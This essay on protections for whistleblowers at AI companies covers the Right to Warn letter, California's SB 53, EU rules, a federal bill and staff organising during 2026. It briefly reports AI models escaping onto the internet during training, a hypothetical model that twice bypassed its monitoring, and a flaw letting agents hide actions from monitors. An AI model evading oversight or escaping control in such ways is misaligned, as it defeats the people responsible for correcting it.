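On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They wanted AI companies not to punish staff for telling outsiders about dangers or, in some circumstances, for revealing confidential information to do so.

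Seven people signed the letter by name, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only one of the seven still working at OpenAI or DeepMind. Six others signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than anyone else about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They said staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account until governments supervised them effectively, but that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.

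Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, such as a factory dumping poison in a river. In 2024, a researcher who revealed that her company was about to release a model that could help someone make a nerve agent might not have been reporting anything illegal, because no US statute set a safety standard for such models. Her employer could then have dismissed her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

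The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with shares or other benefits that people had already earned.
2. To set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, provided that they protected trade secrets.
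4. Not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

### What the companies have done since

Companies have made the most progress on the right to criticise, but the letter's signatories deserve little of the credit. OpenAI had largely dropped its nondisparagement clauses before the letter appeared, and Anthropic relaxed its own a month after it in response to a separate accusation.

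Some AI companies now let staff report concerns anonymously, but mostly to the company itself. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that takes anonymous reports. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. The signatories had also wanted a route to an independent organisation, and anonymity that staff could check for themselves. An employee who calls a company hotline has to trust the company not to trace the call. No large AI company seems to have announced an anonymous route to an independent body. The outside assessors that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 could provide one if staff are allowed to talk to them without their managers finding out.

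Open criticism is harder to assess because it depends on what managers will tolerate. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but its dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 may have left staff unsure which conversations with outsiders are safe.

No company is known to have accepted the fourth request. Confidentiality agreements remain in force, and none of the announced policies allows staff to publish secrets when other ways of raising concerns fail.

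All these commitments were voluntary. In *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) objected that staff could not enforce such commitments unless a law backed them. Google had deleted its pledge on weapons six months before they wrote.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed *SB 53* in September 2025. Its provisions for workers took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The law applies only to "frontier developers", which it defines as companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

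SB 53 gives the strongest protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report either of the following, and need only reasonable cause to believe it:

- the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

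A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee who objects to how the Pentagon uses a model generally can't rely on it.

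Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, compare California's law with the protection for federal government employees, who may report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. Courts have not required those employees to show that a catastrophe is coming. California's law uses almost the same words but ties the danger to a catastrophe.

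The threshold depends on how large the harm would be, not on the expected loss. Suppose a researcher sees a 2% chance that a model will carry out a cyberattack costing $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, and she can report it if 2% counts as a material risk, which the law does not settle. If she instead sees a 50% chance of an attack costing $400 million, the expected loss doubles to $200 million, but the danger falls outside the definition.

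The transparency rules may be more useful to staff. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge and then skips the test, it has broken the law. An employee can report the violation without showing that the model is dangerous.

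SB 53 partly closes the gap that the right-to-warn signatories described, because it makes breaking some promises illegal. But companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

Few employees qualify for SB 53's protection when they report a danger. An engineer who trains models and notices a problem probably doesn't, because managing risk is not her job. The law's definition of who qualifies also doesn't mention contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An older California statute still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53.

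SB 53 protects an employee's report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside safety organisations, however serious the danger. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). But OpenAI had reportedly told staff that the three shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, a kind of disclosure SB 53 does not protect.

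An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay her legal fees if she wins. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This puts the harder part of the counterfactual test for a dismissal on the employer, who has most of the evidence.

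That rule matters because many disputes are mainly about whose account is true. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, though, because child safety in a consumer product falls well outside its definition of a catastrophe.

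Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. Each month, they must tell anyone who made a report what they have done about it. Every quarter, they must show the reports to officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the law as a whole but credited it with supporting internal reports and requiring companies to remind staff of their rights.

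### The European Union's rules

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the existing Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 to anyone who reports "infringements" of the Act. European law also ties protection to illegal conduct, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce the serious risks those models create.

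In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened its own reporting channel. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer the office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without giving their names. The Commission's separate channel for complaints from the public requires people to identify themselves.

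Staff could report to the EU's AI Office for eight months before they had legal protection against retaliation, which began on 2 August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). Until then, they had to rely on secrecy to keep their jobs. Some member states may still be slow to apply the protection, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act.

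On the same date the AI Office gained the power to act on what it learns. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, a large developer that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

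The directive also protects some people who go public. They must usually have reported to the authorities first and received no adequate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public straight away if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent danger to the public interest or the authorities are unlikely to deal with it. This protection comes close to the fourth request in the right-to-warn letter, but it applies only to breaches of the law.

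None of this covers DeepMind's many employees in London, because Britain has left the EU. British law does protect workers who report that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector employees who report a danger. On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers who do so. In his office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he said that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging staff from speaking to the federal government, including Congress.

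The bill would protect people who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic or involve breaking a law. The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but would not offer financial rewards like those the SEC pays.

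The bill would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the person's own employer, and someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double their lost pay (Legisletter's *S. 1792*). Companies could not use contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. The right-to-warn signatories would still not get everything they asked for, because the bill does not cover reports to the press or an independent safety organisation.

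The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

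Congress could also weaken California's law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would replace state safety laws for the most powerful models with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its supporters hoped for a hearing in November. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* reports that Anthropic has also circulated a draft that would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Even if California's protections for employees survived such a law, staff could no longer use them to report a company for breaking its published safety plan, because the state could not require it to publish one.

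### A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous

Suppose a researcher tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into computer networks without human help. The model has twice bypassed its monitoring software. She thinks it could cause billions of dollars in damage. Her managers disagree and intend to keep using the model inside the company. The company has followed its published framework, and she knows of no law it has broken.

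Her position depends heavily on where she works, and in California on her job too.

| Where she works | Does the law protect a warning about danger alone? | Whom she can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California, assessing risks | Yes, if the danger meets the catastrophic threshold | The attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| California, in another job | Probably not | The authorities or her managers, but only about lawbreaking |
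| New York | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | A supervisor or a public body |
| Most other US states | Probably not | Nobody, with reliable protection |
| The EU | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Her employer, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in limited cases |

An employee who assesses risks in California has a good case for protection under SB 53 if she finds that her company's model might carry out a cyberattack without human oversight or escape the company's control, and that the damage could exceed $1 billion. She can give the attorney general her test results even if her contract makes them confidential, because the company cannot legally enforce a contract that prevents this report. SB 53 would not protect her if the company dismissed her for sending the results to a friend at an outside safety organisation.

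In Texas, for example, she could send the same results to a federal agency, but she would need another law to protect her from being fired for it. If the company had lied to investors about the model's safety, she could report that to the SEC. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests relying on the labour law that protects joint action over working conditions, which it says include auditing requirements and the staffing of safety teams. That law may not protect this researcher, because she is acting alone and her complaint is about danger to the public.

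EU protection is harder to establish because the model is unreleased, and the AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market. However, the directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. She could probably report now if the company planned to release the model in Europe next month without dealing with the danger, but her protection would be much less certain if it meant only to use the model internally. Someone in San Francisco could also send the AI Office an anonymous report, but would probably have to rely on US law if the company identified and dismissed her.

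### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, even from sincere critics. If an employee publishes a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, competitors can copy it and the company can't take it back. A detailed account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone else's model do the same. Staff may also write less frankly about problems if they expect colleagues to publish their emails.

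An employee may also be wrong, because she sees only part of the evidence. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, and in any year each has a 1% chance of mistaking a harmless test result for a grave danger. If everyone who made this mistake went public, there would be about ten false alarms a year. If a real danger arose once every five years, people would hear about 50 false alarms for each real danger, and would probably stop paying attention.

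The right-to-warn letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. It also said that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. It claimed the freedom to go to the public only when there was no such process or the process had failed.

The companies' objections are much weaker when an employee goes to a regulator, who can investigate ten alarms a year and hear the company's side without publishing anything. California exempts employees' reports from public records laws, and its attorney general must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security before passing a report to other officials. An internal process alone would not be enough, because the managers who receive a warning may be in a hurry to release the model, as OpenAI's executives reportedly were before the Hugging Face break-in.

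The signatories left open who decides that a process has failed. Suppose a board spends two months on a researcher's report and concludes that she is wrong. She may think the process has failed even though the directors think it worked. A company could reasonably refuse to let her settle the question herself and then publish its secrets. The European directive handles this better by setting deadlines and listing when someone may go public. It also treats revealing a trade secret as lawful if the person met those conditions.

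### Whether anyone has used these protections

It is too early to know how many people have reported under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of employees' reports, without identifying details. The European Commission does not appear to have published figures for its channel. A retaliation lawsuit would be easier for outsiders to see. However, the three researchers and the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 probably wouldn't have strong cases under SB 53.

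Earlier reports to the authorities had little visible effect. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. Cortese and colleagues write that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. Soon after his letters became public, Microsoft did block several of the prompts he had complained about. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts has led to no announced penalty, and OpenAI had already changed its exit terms after Vox published them.

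In both cases the company acted after publicity, and no regulator is known to have acted first. This is a reason to doubt that it is enough for laws to protect reports to officials but not to journalists, though officials in 2024 had no AI safety law to enforce. The public may also be unable to tell when a report under the new laws has succeeded. If the attorney general questioned a company after an employee's warning and the company quietly delayed a model, the public might learn only that his office had received one more report.

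## Organising across rival companies: unions and the 2026 calls to slow down

A company that gives in to its staff may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. Researchers who want slower AI development therefore have a reason to organise at several companies at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that leading developers increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none of them could risk slowing down alone.

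Suppose researchers at one company threaten to leave unless it delays a new model by six months. Losing them would cost the company $1.5 billion, but delaying while its rival carries on as normal would cost it $2 billion in sales lost to the rival, so it refuses. Now suppose the rival's researchers make the same threat. If both companies delay, most customers wait, and each company loses only $300 million. If one refuses to delay, its researchers leave, and with a weaker model it takes only $1 billion of business from the other. After the $1.5 billion cost of losing its researchers, it ends up $500 million worse off, so delaying is cheaper. The threat can therefore work if researchers at both companies make it, even though it fails at one company alone. It fails again if a third company, whose staff have made no such threat, releases its own model.

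Executives can't easily make this agreement themselves because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to hold back a product. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. A good purpose may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Two people cited in a *New York Times* report carried by *The Irish Times* said AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause.

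Google and OpenAI staff had already asked their employers, in a joint letter in February 2026, to hold the same limits on military use as Anthropic. OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement the next day. The calls to slow down that summer drew far more people, including some of the executives.

### The letter of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, models in training had found a way onto the internet about two months earlier, and the problem had then grown worse. Nine people told The Irish Times that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do. Many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly.

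"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and another 90 had signed by the next day.

The signatories argued that if AI systems can do most of the work of building better AI systems, each generation could speed up work on the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. They wrote that this could advance AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Society might then need more time, but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

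The employees asked for preparations for a slowdown rather than for a slowdown itself, a difference many newspaper readers will have missed. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow development. Fortune (2026) more accurately reported that they wanted tools to slow it "if it ever becomes necessary".

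*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the commentator thezvi, includes a count that Andrew Trask made on the first evening. Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Some senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, co-founders |
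| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety |

Meta's chief scientist signed too. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Some may have worked for less sympathetic companies or wanted to avoid strangers' attention, but the number of withheld names suggests that signing even an approved letter felt risky to some people.

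Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, thought the signatories had softened the message too much. They had opened by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilisation, the authorities would close it. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would do much against machines that could improve themselves.

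thezvi agreed with much of this but defended the wording. Someone could sign without accepting any particular estimate of the danger or believing that the time to slow down had come, and that made it possible to recruit chief scientists. A blunter statement would probably have had fewer and less powerful signatories.

The same compromise makes the letter hard to assess as a staff protest. The signatories didn't oppose any decision by their employers, and the companies could endorse the request without delaying a model. Addressing the government also avoided the antitrust problem, because US law generally lets competitors petition the government together. The letter showed that concern was widespread and shared by leaders at several companies, but it didn't test whether staff could make an unwilling employer slow down.

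### Coxon resigns and the chief executives respond

Political pressure was growing before the next large staff protest. On 3 September, the lawmakers who sponsored three state AI safety laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who gave up his unvested shares, announced his resignation five days later. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He told an interviewer that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his fear that AI was developing faster than companies could control it. He said his decision to leave had been "a gradual emotional thing" until it "kind of snapped".

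Many of his colleagues agreed with him. "Jacob took the group chat public," one wrote to others at Anthropic, according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still worked there, posted that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind, who resigned the next month over Google's military work, also warned that AI might kill everyone.

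In private, staff went further than they had in July. Six people told the newspaper that some employees were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. At a meeting that week, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its competitors. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards.

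On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly expressed support. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would admit "embedded evaluators", who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI the same day.

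### Whether staff caused the pledges

The pledges easily pass the timing test. Coxon's resignation led to several days of public criticism and private demands, and the chief executives then made promises they hadn't made before. Altman's remarks to his staff also suggest that he thought he had to answer them.

It is harder to tell whether Amodei would have published the essay without Coxon. Anthropic had published research on recursive self-improvement in June, and when it endorsed the July letter, it said the research pointed to a need for ways to pace development. Amodei had signed that letter and had argued for regulation the year before, so nobody needed to persuade him that the danger was real. Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published the essay more than what he believed.

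OpenAI had begun trying outside assessors well before Altman's pledge. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The pilot started a week before the July letter appeared and seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so neither could have prompted it.

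Both companies also had to worry about Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who disagree on most subjects but were both calling for investigations. The companies wanted a high price for their planned share offerings, which gave them a reason to look well run after a frightening accident, but also a reason to keep releasing products. Executives also worried that Chinese companies would overtake them if they slowed down.

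Staff pressure probably helps explain the timing of the pledges, and perhaps why Altman matched Anthropic's so quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from the same small group of researchers, and OpenAI would have looked worse to them if it had refused what its competitor had just offered. But the break-in is the stronger explanation, because it frightened staff, politicians and executives at the same time. Without it, Coxon would have had a much smaller audience.

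### What the companies had delivered by December

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own job:

- **Apollo Research** will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
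- **Transluce** will examine the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to judge whether its models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models while they train, mainly so that OpenAI's own researchers can fix problems.

Many AI safety researchers thought the access fell well short of what Altman had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool staff use to discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

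| What an employee can usually do | What the assessors can do |
|---|---|
| Stay for years | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks at first |
| Read colleagues' messages | No access to Slack |
| Talk to anyone at work | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
| Notice problems outside their own job | Each works within an agreed scope |

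Apollo's terms matter most for employees who want to report a danger. Those on the approved list can speak to the assessors. If anyone else contacts them, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, so an engineer who isn't on the list can't bypass her managers by going to the assessors in confidence. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors could ask to interview people who were not on the list.

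Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. thezvi reports that Transluce, by contrast, can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include the most dangerous ones.

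METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but it had wanted to survey misbehaviour more broadly and analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR were still negotiating the scope of a second assessment. thezvi adds that none of the four will do what he considers an evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI says in its defence that there are no agreed standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A company also has good reason not to open every internal conversation to outsiders, some of whom work with its competitors. But Altman promised employee-like access in September, when he could have promised a limited pilot. The fairest judgement for now is that OpenAI has partly carried out this concession.

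It is also unclear whether staff obtained even that much. In announcing the programme, OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed with President Trump in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. California had sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the accord was the reason for the programme, OpenAI might have set it up whatever its staff said.

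Amodei published a second essay in late November or early December. According to thezvi's weekly review, he listed five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. His description of those steps is the company's own account, so it needs the outside checking he had recommended in September.

Neither pledge has visibly slowed the release of new models. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google released two Gemini models. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time that month, according to another of thezvi's reviews. Release dates are an imperfect measure, since a company could slow its research while finishing products already under way. Altman also said OpenAI had halted some work after the break-in. But outsiders could see no sign of the pause that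 staff had asked for in September.

### The coalition and the unions

Some staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. The work on an open letter ends once people have signed it, but the September pledges had no deadline, and somebody had to keep asking about them.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to provide something more lasting. It began as an informal project to seek stronger safeguards and help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned. She said people considering leaving should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition supports interested employees and studies ways to organise them, but it has no legal power to bargain for anyone.

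Google's staff had gone further towards a conventional union. The Alphabet Workers Union went public in January 2021 with a little over 200 members and later grew past 1,000. Anyone who works for Google's parent company can join, including contractors, but the union represents only its members. US employers have to bargain with a union only if a majority of a particular group of workers supports it, so Google can ignore this one's demands.

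Even winning a majority may not be enough. In April 2023 a group of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join the union. Google refused to bargain, saying that another company, Cognizant, employed them. Cognizant's contract with Google ended the next year, and the workers lost their jobs.

Google DeepMind workers in Britain voted in May 2026 to unionise in an effort to stop the company supplying AI for military use (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). They were still trying to build the union that autumn. A British union can apply to a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to make an employer recognise it. But compulsory recognition normally covers only pay, hours and holidays, so Google would not have to negotiate over its work for the Pentagon. British law also protects strikes only when they are mainly about matters such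 as pay, working conditions and dismissals, so a strike purely against military contracts would probably not be protected.

Meta's staff have a complaint that fits labour law much better. More than 1,600 of them signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI models. One worker in London changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and began recruiting colleagues. Bansal writes that companies have laid off about 400,000 technology workers since the start of 2025, in some cases explicitly because of AI. Fear of replacement now gives people who have never worried about extinction a reason to join a union, although AI also makes some of them easier to replace.

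### Scott Alexander's case for organising

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest argument for unions at AI companies in late 2026. He doesn't think staff need to win an election or even use the word "union". Two employees could call themselves a research council and start making demands. If a dozen leading researchers threatened to stop work, the company would want to negotiate, because each might be worth tens of millions of dollars and they would be almost impossible to replace.

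Alexander's most original proposal is for unions at rival companies to coordinate. In his example, OpenAI's managers order researchers to build a looped transformer, a model that runs information through the same layers repeatedly and so does more of its reasoning where people can't read it. The staff refuse, and Altman answers that Anthropic will build one first. OpenAI's organisers then call Anthropic's, who promise to strike if their own company tries. Neither company now has to worry that the other will get ahead. Alexander thinks two unions could even negotiate the beginnings of a pause and press their employers to adopt it, and that governments could later build on it.

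He also sees advantages for executives who already take safety seriously. Companies struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can hold them to their word. Outsiders would have more reason to trust a promise if organised staff would investigate and protest when managers broke it. OpenAI's evaluator pledge is an obvious candidate for this kind of enforcement.

Much of this depends on two areas of American law, and he is more reliable on the general principles than on his examples.

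Employees don't need a formal union to have legal protection when they act together. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities", meaning joint action for employees' "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the rights of seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. But because the Act excludes supervisors and managers, it would not protect several of the people whose departure would hurt a company most.

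A cause must also relate to the employees' own interests at work. Alexander's best example is recursive self-improvement, which is plainly a workplace matter because it would automate researchers' jobs. With auditing and the staffing of safety teams, more depends on how staff present their complaint. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nurses who had reported excessive heat at a nursing home, because they had acted out of concern for the residents rather than over their own working conditions. AI researchers who campaign to protect the public could lose for the same reason.

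Employees who criticise their company in public also risk being lawfully dismissed. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute at the time, but the leaflets didn't mention it. An OpenAI employee who tells reporters that a model is unsafe, without connecting the warning to a dispute about work, may be in much the same position.

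Another problem with the looped transformer example is that American law generally doesn't protect people who refuse one part of the job while staying at work on full pay. The researchers would have more legal protection if they stopped work altogether. Alexander notes that a company may replace strikers and then dismiss them because their jobs have been filled. This slightly overstates the risk, since permanently replaced strikers are usually entitled to return when suitable jobs open up.

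He is right that antitrust law gives unions more freedom than companies. Since 1941 the Supreme Court has largely exempted a union that acts in its members' interest and does not combine with outside groups. But in 1965 the court held that a union can lose the exemption by agreeing with one set of employers to impose terms on others. If Altman privately encouraged OpenAI's staff to get a promise from Anthropic's, the arrangement could look like an agreement between the two companies made through their unions. Demands about the design of an AI model are also much further from ordinary union demands than those about wages.

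Alexander admits in a footnote that his example may be on the edge of legality. He would welcome a test case because he expects good publicity and weak penalties, and thinks a court might take longer to rule than companies take to build AGI. That is a considerable gamble to recommend to other people, since anyone who loses business because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

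The US Supreme Court has ruled on a strike with a political purpose. In 1980 an American dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. In one case, the Court ruled that a judge could not order the strikers back to work just because their motive was political. In another, it held that the boycott was illegal because it harmed an importer that had no dispute with the union. AI staff who stopped work over their own company's research would be in a stronger legal position than the dockworkers, but they would have to avoid pressuring suppliers and customers.

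Alexander's answer to most of these difficulties is that the scarcity of leading researchers protects them more than the law does. A company that dismissed dozens of them would damage itself and make national news, whether or not the dismissals were legal. This is plausible for a large group of senior people, but less convincing for the first two employees standing behind a sign, whom a company could dismiss as easily as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

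### What could go wrong with joint pressure

Organising across companies has a serious weakness, because support differs so much between them. In July, almost 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with about 2% at Google and DeepMind and hardly anyone at xAI. If staff pressure works in proportion to support, it will slow Anthropic the most and xAI the least. If Anthropic's researchers forced a six-month delay and Google's managed one month, Google would gain five months on the company whose staff worry most about safety, and the most advanced models might still appear almost as soon as before. Astral Codex Ten concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could build a design that two unions had blocked. The plan therefore works best when governments take it up, which is also what the July signatories wanted.

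A union might not support a slowdown. It has to attract members, and most staff at every company did not sign the July letter. A majority union would also have to represent colleagues who want higher pay, faster releases or military contracts. The most effective joint action by employees of AI companies so far restored Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and protected the value of their shares. Anthropic's share offering gives its employees a similar interest in the company's share price, though once they can sell, they have less to lose by criticising the company. Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity.

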